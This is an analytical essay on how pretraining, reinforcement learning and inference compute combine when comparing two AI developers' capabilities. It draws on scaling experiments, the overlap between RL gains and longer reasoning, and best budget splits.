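The first tenfold increase in pretraining raises the points gained from RL and from further pretraining by the same proportion, so the stage weight doesn't change. After the second tenfold increase, the pretraining slope has started to fall while the RL slope is still rising, so the weight increases by more than a third. A rising $g$ therefore makes the stages complements only if it rises faster than the value of more pretraining does.

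### How the best split changes with the budget

Another chess result avoids the problem of scale. For each model size and total compute budget, Shen and colleagues looked for the division between pretraining and RL that gave the highest pass@1. With small budgets, the best division put nearly all of the compute into pretraining, because extra RL did not make up for a weaker starting model. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

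Rescaling the benchmark scores doesn't change the best split as long as their order stays the same, so the benchmark's curvature can't produce this trend. The best split also gives a rough weight for RL compute. At that split, one more FLOP gives the same gain in either stage, so the RL weight equals RL compute divided by pretraining compute. If RL gets 5% of the combined compute, its weight is about 0.05, and if it gets 32%, its weight is about 0.47.

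The researchers also used the joint law to predict the best split for larger models, searching 400 splits at each budget. The RL share of the best split rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million, equivalent to weights of 0.25 and 0.39. Ord's one third lies between them, probably by coincidence, since his data came from language models. The exact shares are uncertain because many splits score almost as well as the best one, but the range of near-best splits shifts towards RL as compute grows. If language models follow the same pattern, a weight measured on models descended from GPT-4o is too low for the stronger base models of 2026.

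### One attempt or sixteen

All of these results use pass@1, which RL raised in every run. For the 20-million-parameter model, pass@16 rose sharply at the start of RL and slowly after that. For the larger models, it stayed nearly flat and in some cases fell slightly, and using the same compute for more pretraining often raised it more than RL did.

Shen and colleagues traced this to how RL changes the probability the model assigns to each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also sometimes raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already favoured. A model that has become more confident in a wrong move will tend to repeat it in all sixteen attempts.

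The stage weight for RL therefore depends on how the developer uses the model. A's RL lead counts in full if users see a single answer. If the system makes sixteen attempts and a checker picks a correct one, the chess results suggest that the same lead could add almost nothing for larger models. So A's RL and inference leads partly overlap.

### The same test on mathematics text

The chess numbers do not carry over to language models, because the loss above the floor falls much faster with more data in chess than in language, and a chess puzzle has one correct answer that can be found without knowledge of the world. To test whether the same pattern appears in language models, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with one of about 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from web pages about mathematics, and saved 14 versions between 10 billion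 and 200 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each version on written solutions and trained it with up to 3,000 steps of RL on mathematics problems.

Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and this relationship was tighter at higher RL compute. The RL slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. The researchers found this on 500 held-out problems and also reported fits on two public benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH.

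The replication is encouraging, but it tests less than the chess study does. It used only one model size, so it can't show how the slope depends on size, and all 14 versions came from a single pretraining run. The pretraining text was mostly about the subject of the RL tasks. A general-purpose model gets a much smaller share of its text from any one subject, so an extra trillion tokens might improve its RL slope less.

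### When the starting model is too weak

Other experiments suggest that below some level of pretraining, RL hardly works. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic word problems, which let them control exactly what each model was trained on. They pretrained every model on 10 billion tokens but varied how many of those tokens came from problems with a second kind of story, such as one set in a school instead of a zoo. They then used that second kind for half of the RL training.

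When problems of the second kind made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the models to solve them. At 1%, the models could solve even the hardest ones after RL, although pretraining had included only simple two-step examples of that kind. The pretraining ratio between these models is exactly 1, yet the value of RL compute ranged from almost nothing to a great deal.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the RL problems, after pretraining models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised the share of problems that the models solved at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128), including on problems with 15 to 20 operations. On problems within the pretraining range, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Pretraining can thus give a model too little ability for RL to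 work or, as measured by pass@128, enough that RL adds nothing.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how little pretraining RL needs by running it on partially pretrained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. After only 4 billion pretraining tokens, RL raised the model's GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%. But between 4 billion and 10 billion pretraining tokens, some runs failed to improve the model, even though they differed from the successful ones only in their random starting conditions. The reported gains at this stage come from the runs that worked, so they overstate what a developer could count on.

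They also tested which kind of extra pretraining makes RL more effective. The original model was trained on 50 billion tokens. A second model had four times as many parameters and was trained on the same text, using about four times the compute. A third was the same size as the original but was trained on an extra 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics, using about 1.2 times the compute. The larger model scored higher than the original on the MATH benchmark before RL but gained no more from RL. The model trained on extra mathematics gained substantially more.

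### Where the slope stops rising

At the other end, the benefit of a better base model may run out. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran RL on mathematics problems with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The share of problems a model failed fell as a power of RL compute, and the exponent depended on model size:

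$$k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

A model with $N_0$ parameters has half the maximum exponent, one with three times as many has three quarters, and one with nine times as many has nine tenths. The gains from size were diminishing beyond 32 billion parameters. At low compute, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one, because a smaller model completes more training steps with the same number of FLOP. A law of the same form also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

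If this extends to commercial models, many may already be on the flat part of the curve. The weight on their RL stage would then barely change with size, and multiplying the ratios with a fixed weight would be a better approximation than we would expect from the chess data. But the law covers only model size. Shen and colleagues found that the number of tokens mattered more than model size, and Tan and colleagues did not vary the amount of pretraining text for a given size.

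The 4-billion-parameter model gained no more from RL than the 1-billion one, which seems to conflict with the finding that larger models learn faster from RL. The amount of pretraining text may explain this. At 50 billion tokens, the larger model had been trained on only 12.5 tokens per parameter, compared with 50 for the smaller one, so it was undertrained for its size.

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, found that gains also level off as the amount of pretraining text grows. They pretrained more than 100 models with up to 4 billion parameters on different numbers of tokens, then applied fine-tuning and RL. Mathematics performance rose quickly at first but changed little after about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and performance on some other reasoning tasks fell with further pretraining. RL raised the 1-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by 5.9 points after 80 billion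 tokens of pretraining, 4.7 after 160 billion and 6.0 after 320 billion.

Those three gains show no sign of a rising slope, but they are not strong evidence against one, because at the chess rate a fourfold increase in tokens would add only about one point to the slope. Shen and colleagues instead attribute the flat scores to pretraining loss, which falls more slowly as tokens increase. The score after RL follows the loss, so it flattens too. This does not explain why some scores fell.

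Further pretraining on mathematics text had a clearer effect. Qi and colleagues gave some models up to 42 billion more tokens of it, and the gain from RL tended to grow with the amount. Without this extra pretraining, models sometimes performed worse after RL than after fine-tuning alone.

The highest performance RL can reach (the ceiling) matters as well as the slope. Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter chess models, because only those runs went on long enough. The ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. Estimating them for larger models would have taken about ten times more RL compute per run. If A and B were both close to their ceilings, the gap from training would depend almost entirely on their base models.

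The studies also agree that the kind of pretraining text matters, and a ratio of pretraining FLOP leaves this out. A has three times B's pretraining compute, but if B used more of its smaller budget on text close to its RL tasks, its RL slope on those tasks could match or exceed A's. The cross term would then favour B on those tasks, even though A leads in both training stages.

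## Where the gains from reinforcement learning and inference overlap

The stage weights used for A and B treat RL and per-query inference as separate advantages, but RL also changes how long a model reasons. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote answers about 18 times longer at the end of RL than at the start, so its higher score came from both training and extra compute on every question. If researchers measure the value of RL while letting answers grow, their figure already includes some of the gain from inference, and multiplying it by a ratio of inference compute counts that gain twice.

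The gains from RL and inference compute can be hard to separate, even within a single training run. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model with RL on competitive programming. Over successive checkpoints, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of reasoning tokens. Each checkpoint had received more RL and also used more tokens than the last, so this trend alone doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

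### A tenfold gain with two sources

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated for Epoch AI that reasoning was equivalent to about ten times more pretraining compute. Comparing o1-high with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond gave a figure of about 9. They made the same kind of comparison on two mathematics benchmarks and with Anthropic's models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The gains for the Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

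Ho and Berg could separate the effects of training and longer thinking because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. They attributed the gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking to training, then divided the full gain by that amount to get the effect of longer thinking. The two effects were roughly equal. Because they multiply, a total gain of 10x would mean about 3.2x from each.

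Ho and Berg call the estimates highly uncertain, and their main worry about the split is token use. Even without extended thinking, 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so the "training" half includes some gains from longer reasoning. Extended thinking multiplied token use by another 10 to 20. The model pairings are also partly guesswork, since OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The gain depends on the test. With the largest thinking budget, 3.7 Sonnet's gain was 4 times higher on a mock version of AIME than on GPQA Diamond.

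On about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked, reasoning models did no better on average than their non-reasoning counterparts. Their examples include guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. On most of the other benchmarks, reasoning models improved by more than 5 percentage points. Benchmarks mostly have answers that are easy to check, which is where reasoning training works best, so 10% probably understates the share of real work that gains nothing. If A and B compete on a task that gains nothing from reasoning, A's advantages in RL and inference don't help, and its lead is just the pretraining ratio of 3.

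### Ord's split at equal length

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used the same Epoch AI data and the same pair of Claude models, but attributed much less of the gain to training. He plotted each score against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic scale. The points for 3.7 Sonnet, with different amounts of thinking, lie close to a straight line, and the point for 3.5 Sonnet lies slightly below it. The vertical distance between that point and the line, which Ord calls the RL boost, compares the two models at the same output length. The rest of the gain comes from moving along the line to longer outputs.

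| Benchmark | RL boost at equal length, points | Gain from longer reasoning, points | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH benchmark, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. The straight line can't be right for scores near 0% or 100%, which affects the mock AIME result most. Ord reports that with every S-shaped curve he tried, the RL boost was still substantially smaller than the gain from longer reasoning.

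Ord's disagreement with Ho and Berg is mostly about how to count the extra tokens that 3.7 Sonnet writes with extended thinking off. Ord counts them as inference, and Ho and Berg leave them in the training half. In a rough calculation on MATH, a gain of 28 points over a factor of 30 is 19 points per OOM, so 2 to 3 times as many tokens are worth 6 to 9 points. Adding the 6-point RL boost gives 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or between a third and just under half. That is close to Ho and Berg's even split, although they measure in pretraining compute and Ord in benchmark points.

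Ord's split is the right one for a comparison that lists inference separately, because it holds reasoning length fixed. But a full comparison needs four systems, the model before and after RL, each with short and long reasoning, and Ord has data on only three. Nobody has measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoning for 30 times as long, and the extra length might not have helped it. In that case, the 28-point gain required both the RL and the extra tokens, and no way of dividing the credit between them would be more correct than another.

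### Does RL raise the ceiling?

A commenter on Ord's later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, objected that more inference helps a model only up to some plateau, and that the point of RL is to raise the plateau. The commenter argued that GPT-5 with a great deal of inference compute is much better than GPT-4 with the same amount, so the two aren't approaching the same level. The commenter also asked whether Ord would expect the purely pretrained version of Grok 4, given 100 times more inference, to match the finished one.

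Ord agreed that RL lets models make productive use of much longer reasoning, and said most of its benefit came from this. But he argued that although the developer pays for the RL only once, it must pay for the long reasoning on every query to get that benefit, so RL does not avoid rising costs per use. The commenter found this reasonable and less contrarian than the essay had sounded, but still expected the next three orders of magnitude of RL compute to help at least as much as the last three, by making even longer reasoning useful.

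In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI takes a middle position. It accepts that RL has enabled models to do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference, including many of the long software tasks used by the evaluator METR. It also accepts that this happens largely through longer outputs, since harder tasks often need more steps and RL doesn't seem to increase the number of steps per token.

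The earlier estimate that B could cut the gap by buying as much inference compute as A holds only if B's model can use that compute. B has done a tenth as much RL as A. If B's answers stop improving at twice their present length, B can't make up the rest of A's fivefold inference lead until it trains further.

### Measurements at equal token budgets

Several 2026 experiments compare models before and after RL with the same number of tokens, though all use far smaller models than Claude. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a pretrained model's answer and let it write the rest. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, starting the answer with a paragraph break and "Okay" raised the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score from 42% to 78%. The version trained with RL scored 75%.

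The cue also lengthened the average answer from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so Wang, Dravid and colleagues cut all the answers off at the same lengths and rescored them. The cued model beat the uncued one at every budget from 1,000 tokens up, and reached the RL model's accuracy with about half the tokens. Other openings produced answers about twice as long as the cue did but scored below the uncued model, so length alone does not explain the gain.

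This looks like the reverse of Ord's result, but the starting points differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a finished assistant that worked through problems step by step. Olmo 3 had only been through pretraining and an extra round of training on selected text, and it often failed to start reasoning at all. Of the synthetic reasoning examples in that extra text, 83% began with "Okay". Much of RL's effect on Olmo was to make it start in the way that led to reasoning it had already learned. A comparison that begins from a raw pretrained model will show a large gain from RL at equal length, but some of that gain is available for almost no compute.

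The cue had a smaller effect in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 AIME problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens. RL raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, and forcing the pre-RL model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of that gain. Using the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5%. However, the RL model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the pre-RL model and 6,217 for the mixed system. A small number of token choices can lead a model to write a much longer answer, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of training from that of inference.

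*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained models on mathematics under different caps on reasoning length, then tested them all with a cap of 4,096 tokens. The results followed the same pattern as when each model was tested under its own training cap, so the difference came mainly from training. Here too, a model trained with a long cap may write more than one trained with a short cap, even under the same test cap.

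The ByteDance experiments show that a better training recipe can raise accuracy at the same answer length. Zhang, Guo and colleagues first trained their model to judge whether solutions were correct, and then to write them. At an average of about 70,000 tokens per answer, it solved about 38% of problems, compared with 33% without the first step. A second change replaced the fixed length limit with a random one, which encouraged the model to shorten correct answers that ran close to the limit. Accuracy then rose more steeply with tokens. Neither change used more inference, so a developer with better RL methods can have an advantage that does not show up in any ratio of tokens.

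### When repeated attempts can replace RL

Extra inference can also mean more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If RL raises $p$ from 1% to 20%, the model without RL needs about 22 attempts to have a 20% chance of at least one success. If $p$ starts at 0.01%, it needs about 2,200 attempts, and if $p$ starts at zero, no number of attempts is enough.

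Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that many benchmark problems are of the first kind. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but models without RL overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts on every benchmark and model family tested. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter model without RL was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Because a correct answer in mathematics can be a lucky guess, they read the reasoning behind the hardest problems solved. Of 25 hard GSM8K questions that the model without RL answered correctly, 24 had at least one sound solution.

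*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After RL, the model solved 29 GSM8K problems that it had previously got wrong, but without RL it also solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The problems are easy and the sample is small. In the same study, continuing RL for 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper treats as a real but modest gain in reasoning.

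Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, tried to turn this into an exchange rate. If an RL-trained model gets $N_{\text{RL}}$ attempts, they estimate that the model without RL needs

$$N_{\text{base}} \approx \alpha\,N_{\text{RL}}^{\beta}$$

attempts to match it, where it may also use a different sampling method. For the MATH problems they set $\beta$ to 0.6. The value of RL, measured in attempts saved, is then $N_{\text{base}}/N_{\text{RL}}$, which shrinks as $N_{\text{RL}}^{-0.4}$. With five attempts it is about half its value with one, and with sixteen about a third. So if A spends its fivefold inference lead on five checked attempts at a mathematics problem, its RL lead is worth less than it would be on a single answer.

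The rule is fairly accurate on average, with an error of 3.4 points across four benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model they developed it on, and 5.0 points on four further benchmarks with seven models. It is much weaker on hard problems. For AIME, they could not distinguish a $\beta$ of 0.6 from a $\beta$ of zero, and testing up to 256 attempts raised the error to 12.5 points. They set $\beta$ to 1 for GPQA, but this value is little evidence about reasoning, because GPQA questions have four options and random guessing would get at least one of 16 attempts right 99% of the time.

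All of these comparisons assume that something can recognise the correct attempt. Unit tests do this for some programs, but most work has no such checker, so the developer has to build one using more inference. The ByteDance system ran 16 parallel lines of reasoning, each with up to 16 rounds of checking and revision. Its single final answer was as accurate as its underlying model was with 16 attempts and a perfect judge. Without that judge, the system used 7.6 million tokens per problem, roughly seven times the approximately 1.1 million that 16 answers of 70,000 tokens each would take.

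Changing how a model samples its words can avoid the need for a checker. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses repeated resampling to favour answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. It reports single-answer accuracy that matches and sometimes exceeds RL's. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested three models on the MATH subset and found that this method gained 2 to 4 points, while RL gained about 13 points on each model. On AIME the method gave no consistent gain, and more of the answers ran out of tokens or fell into repetition.

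The longer the task, the less well extra attempts substitute for training. Say a task needs 10 correct steps, and RL raises the reliability of each step from 90% to 98%. It would take about four attempts without RL to match one attempt with it. For a task with 100 steps, it would take about 5,400. These figures are only an illustration, but they suggest why the commenter's argument about a ceiling is stronger for agents that work for hours than for competition mathematics.

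RL struggles when success is this rare. GRPO learns by comparing several attempts at one problem, so it has nothing to learn from if they all fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a remedy in which a teacher gives limited help on problems just beyond the model's reach, so that some attempts succeed. Models trained this way improved on pass@256 more consistently than models trained with ordinary RL. The finding that RL only makes existing abilities easier to reach may therefore depend on the training method as well as the length of training.

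### Correcting A's lead over B

Suppose researchers measure A's extra RL and longer reasoning together, as Ho and Berg did, and find that the combination is worth 10 times more pretraining compute. A's gap in pretraining units is then 3 × 10 = 30. Multiplying this by the inference ratio gives 30 × 5^(2/3), or about 88, with Ord's weight, and 150 without it. Both figures count the longer reasoning twice.

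Leaving out the inference ratio avoids counting inference twice, and so does removing inference from the measured gain. Dividing the gain of 10 by 5^(2/3), or 2.9, leaves 3.4 for RL at equal length. Multiplying 3, 3.4 and 2.9 then gives 30, the same as 3 × 10. A measured gain also applies only to the token ratio at which it was measured. Ho and Berg measured their tenfold gain with 20 to 60 times more tokens than the older model used, so it can't be applied to A, whose ratio is 5.

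The same problem can hide in a stage weight. Let $\lambda$ be the number of OOMs by which answers lengthen for each OOM of RL compute. If answers are free to grow, the measured RL weight is

$$a_{\text{free}} = a_{\text{fixed}} + \lambda b$$

where $a_{\text{fixed}}$ is the weight at constant length. A formula that lists inference separately needs $a_{\text{fixed}}$. In the R1-Zero run, length grew about in proportion to the number of steps and compute as its square, so $\lambda$ is one half. With Ord's inference weight of two thirds, $\lambda b$ is one third, the same as his entire RL weight. If o1's answers lengthened in this way and OpenAI's chart allowed it, the RL slope he read from the chart would contain nothing except longer answers.

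The token savings from o1 to o3 are evidence against that extreme, unless better methods account for all of them. The range for A and B is as follows.

| How much of Ord's RL weight is longer answers | $a_{\text{fixed}}$ | Gap in pretraining units | Gap in the joint unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 19 | 4.3 |
| Half | 0.17 | 13 | 4.0 |
| All | 0 | 8.8 | 3.7 |

Double counting can raise the gap in pretraining units from 8.8 to 19, but it changes the gap in the joint unit by less than a fifth.

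### One query and the whole fleet

The inference ratio of 5 compares compute per query, not total inference capacity. The two are easy to confuse because outsiders can estimate total capacity more easily, using chip purchases. Suppose B has 1,000 units of inference compute a day and answers 1,000 queries with one unit each, while A has 10,000 units. If A's customers send 2,000 queries a day, A can spend 5 units on each. If they send 10,000, A can spend only 1, the same as B, so inference gives it no advantage.

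Only the compute per query affects how good an answer is, but a developer can move much of its fleet onto a problem it cares about. A could use its whole day's capacity on one query, if its model can use that much.

In the discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord explains why ordinary users rarely get this much compute per query. Inference costs grow with time, the number of users and how much each one uses the system, so a larger market doesn't spread them out as it does training costs. Many consumers pay about $1 a day, and he doubts that most would pay more than about $10 a day in the near future. That allows one more order of magnitude of compute per query, after which it could rise only as fast as efficiency improves. The commenter replied that customers will pay far more once models can do longer and more valuable tasks. Ord thought this plausible in some industrial uses, such as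 coding, but remained sceptical. Either way, a ratio measured on a public chatbot can be well below the ratio in a developer's own research.

### Cheaper inference improves both stages

RL consists largely of running the model. Before each update, the model writes many attempts, called rollouts, at a batch of problems. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that rollouts took 49% of the time of a training step on one workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. They cite other measurements ranging from about 70% to more than 90%. Rollouts use the same kind of software that serves customers, but the slowest attempt in a batch can hold up the whole update. Long answers also slow training. When the ByteDance model's answers averaged about 100,000 tokens, a single RL step took about 4 hours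 on 256 Nvidia A100 chips.

RL also uses a smaller share of a chip's peak speed than pretraining does. In its estimates of training costs, Epoch AI assumes 5–20% for RL and 15–35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a FLOP of RL takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining.

Faster inference therefore speeds up training too. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once, which saves time without changing the distribution of answers. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports using it in RL at Nvidia for models with 8 billion to 122 billion parameters. Rollouts ran 1.48 to 2.25 times faster, and training as a whole ran 1.19 to 1.88 times faster. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports speedups of about 2 times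 for rollouts and 1.7 times for training as a whole in a large run.

The overall gain is smaller because the rest of the step takes as long as before. If rollouts take a share $f$ of the time and become $s$ times faster, training speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

When rollouts take 70% of training time, doubling their speed makes training 1.54 times faster. If only A had this improvement and spent the savings on more RL and longer reasoning, its effective RL compute would rise by a factor of 1.54 and its effective inference compute per query by a factor of 2. Under Ord's weights, this is equivalent to 1.54^(1/3) × 2^(2/3), or about 1.8 times as much pretraining compute. Both gains are real, even though they come from the same improvement. But stage ratios measured in tokens already include the speed-up, so multiplying by 1.8 again as an algorithmic advantage would count it twice.

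## When the total budget can replace the stage ratios

Outsiders can often estimate a developer's total compute. For example, Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. How a developer divides its compute between stages is much harder to find out. But if two developers get the same returns from each stage and both divide their budgets well, the ratio of their compute in each stage will be close to the ratio of their total budgets, so the budget ratio is enough to estimate the gap.

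### What a poor split costs

Take training alone, with a weight of 1 for pretraining and Ord's one third for RL. A developer with a training budget $T$ that puts a share $s$ of it into RL has effective compute proportional to

$$E = (1-s)T \times (sT)^{1/3} = T^{4/3} \times (1-s)\,s^{1/3}$$

The budget and the split are separate factors, so the best split is the same for small and large developers. The split factor is largest when $s$ is 25%. In general, the best share for a stage is its weight divided by the sum of the weights.

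| RL share of training budget | Effective compute, compared with the best split | Equivalent budget, if split well |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 5% | 74% | 80% |
| 10% | 88% | 91% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 84% | 88% |
| 75% | 48% | 58% |

Getting the ratio of RL to pretraining compute wrong by a factor of two loses only 5 or 6% of effective compute, because near the best split, moving compute between stages gains almost as much in one as it loses in the other. The losses are larger farther from the best split, at about 16% for a 50% RL share and 26% for a 5% share.

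If two developers split their budgets in the same way and one has three times the budget, it has three times as much compute in each stage. This is equivalent to 3 × 3^(1/3) = 3^(4/3), or about 4.3 times as much pretraining compute. That lead falls to 3.2 if the larger developer puts only 5% of its budget into RL while the smaller one splits its budget optimally, and rises to 5.8 if the roles are reversed. In the joint unit, the lead is 3 when the splits are the same, and ranges from 2.4 to 3.8 across these two cases.

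The training totals for A and B are 40 and 11, a ratio of 3.6. Raising that ratio to the power 4/3 gives a gap of 5.6, whereas the weighted stage ratios give 3 × 10^(1/3), or 6.5. The two estimates differ only because A's RL share is exactly 25%, the optimum for these weights, while B's is 9%, which lowers B's effective compute by about 13%. Once the totals are known, A's tenfold RL lead adds little information.

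An error in the RL weight also has little effect. If the true weight were two thirds, the best RL share would be 40%, and a developer still at 25% would lose 9%. In the chess experiments, the best share also rose with the budget, which fixed weights can't reproduce. The assumption that the stages multiply matters more. If they were partial bottlenecks, with a $\rho$ of −1 and the same best split, a 5% RL share would be equivalent to losing 46% of the budget instead of 20%.

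The relevant share is a share of spending, not of FLOPs. If a FLOP of RL takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining, as Epoch AI's assumptions about chip use imply, a developer that spends 25% of its training budget on RL uses only about 14% of its training FLOPs for RL.

### Training and inference

Ege Erdil made a similar argument about training and inference for Epoch AI in 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each training token takes about three times as much compute as an inference token, because training also has to calculate how to change the model's parameters. Training and inference therefore appeared to use similar amounts of compute per year, which seemed an odd coincidence.

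Erdil assumes for simplicity that ten times more training compute allows ten times less inference compute at the same performance. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference. Using 10 units for each would give users equally good answers with a total of 20 units instead of 101. Using 100 units for training and 1 for inference would bring the total back to 101. The total is lowest when training and inference use the same amount of compute.

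The trade need not be one for one. If $\beta$ OOMs of training compute can replace $\alpha$ OOMs of inference compute, the best share for training is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

In Erdil's example, one OOM of training replaces two of inference, so training should get two thirds of the budget. A developer that splits 300 units evenly can raise training by 0.1 OOMs and cut inference by 0.2, which lowers the total to 283 with no loss of performance. If it starts with 200 units of training and 100 of inference, the same change raises the total to 315. The best split would put ten times as much into one as the other only if $\alpha$ were ten times $\beta$ or a tenth of it, and he saw no evidence for values that extreme. For an inference weight of $b$, the best training share is $1/(1+b)$, which is 60% with Ord's weight.

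The argument assumes that developers can move compute freely between training and inference and that they forecast demand correctly. It also ignores the falling price of compute, which favours inference because most of it happens later, and the possibility that memory bandwidth limits inference more than training. Erdil thought these would not change the broad result. He was more worried that a developer might use every available technique for saving inference and still find that inference dominates its costs. However, the trade has to hold only near the split that the developer actually uses, which is a fairly weak requirement.

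His inference total covers the whole fleet, so a budget that includes inference indicates quality only if both developers answer about the same number of queries. If they do, and the weights are 1 for pretraining, one third for reinforcement learning and two thirds for inference, a threefold total budget is worth 3², or 9, times as much pretraining compute. If the larger developer also answers three times as many queries, it has no more inference compute per query, and its lead falls to 4.3 times.

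### The split within RL

RL compute is itself divided among writing attempts, scoring them and updating the model. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) held total RL compute roughly fixed and varied this division while training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on math problems. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

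When simple rules scored the attempts, the 3-billion-parameter model often reached the highest training reward with about 72% of the compute going to updates. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning, the best share for updates was about 44%, because the scoring model used part of the budget.

The best split also depended on the test. Accuracy on final answers was usually highest with the most updates, while a model that judged the quality of the reasoning gave its highest scores to a middle setting. But the differences were small. For each scoring method, the judge's average scores for the three settings were within 2.3 points of each other on a 100-point scale. The best accuracies under the five scoring methods ranged from 69.8% to 71.4%, a spread that chance could produce on 500 problems. These results are consistent with a flat optimum, although the study covers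 one model family and few repeated runs. They are weaker support for comparing two developers by their RL totals, since one might use a compute-intensive scoring model and the other simple rules.

### What developers actually spend

Developers have not always split compute well between pretraining and post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until about September 2024 used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. That made sense while extra post-training compute brought little benefit, but new reasoning methods suddenly made it a poor split. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI suggests that $2 million of the new post-training on top of $20 million of pretraining could match $2 million of the old post-training on top of $200 million of pretraining.

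OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 at full scale. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments and post-training data than OpenAI had time for while rivals were releasing strong models. OpenAI instead scaled post-training on a smaller model to produce GPT-5.

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis described RL spending as generally small compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 showed RL compute roughly equal to pretraining compute. With an RL weight of one third, an even split would give 16% less effective compute than the best split. An even split would be best if the weight were 1, so xAI either used too much compute on RL or got better returns from it than Ord found for o1.

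The highest shares reported for 2026 are for Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Digital Applied, a marketing firm, reports that Cursor scaled RL 20-fold for its Composer 1.5 model in February, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. For Composer 2.5, which followed in May, BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart in which Cursor's own training accounts for 85% of the compute. Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, open models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, account for 7.5% each. Cursor's part included some further pretraining, so the RL share is below 85%.

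The newest disclosure from a leading developer covers total compute and doesn't separate pretraining from RL. Anthropic stated that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, and backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure covers both stages. Anthropic also estimated that safety work used 6% of its research compute during one week in July and AI-driven research used 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026), but these figures don't show the split between training stages either.

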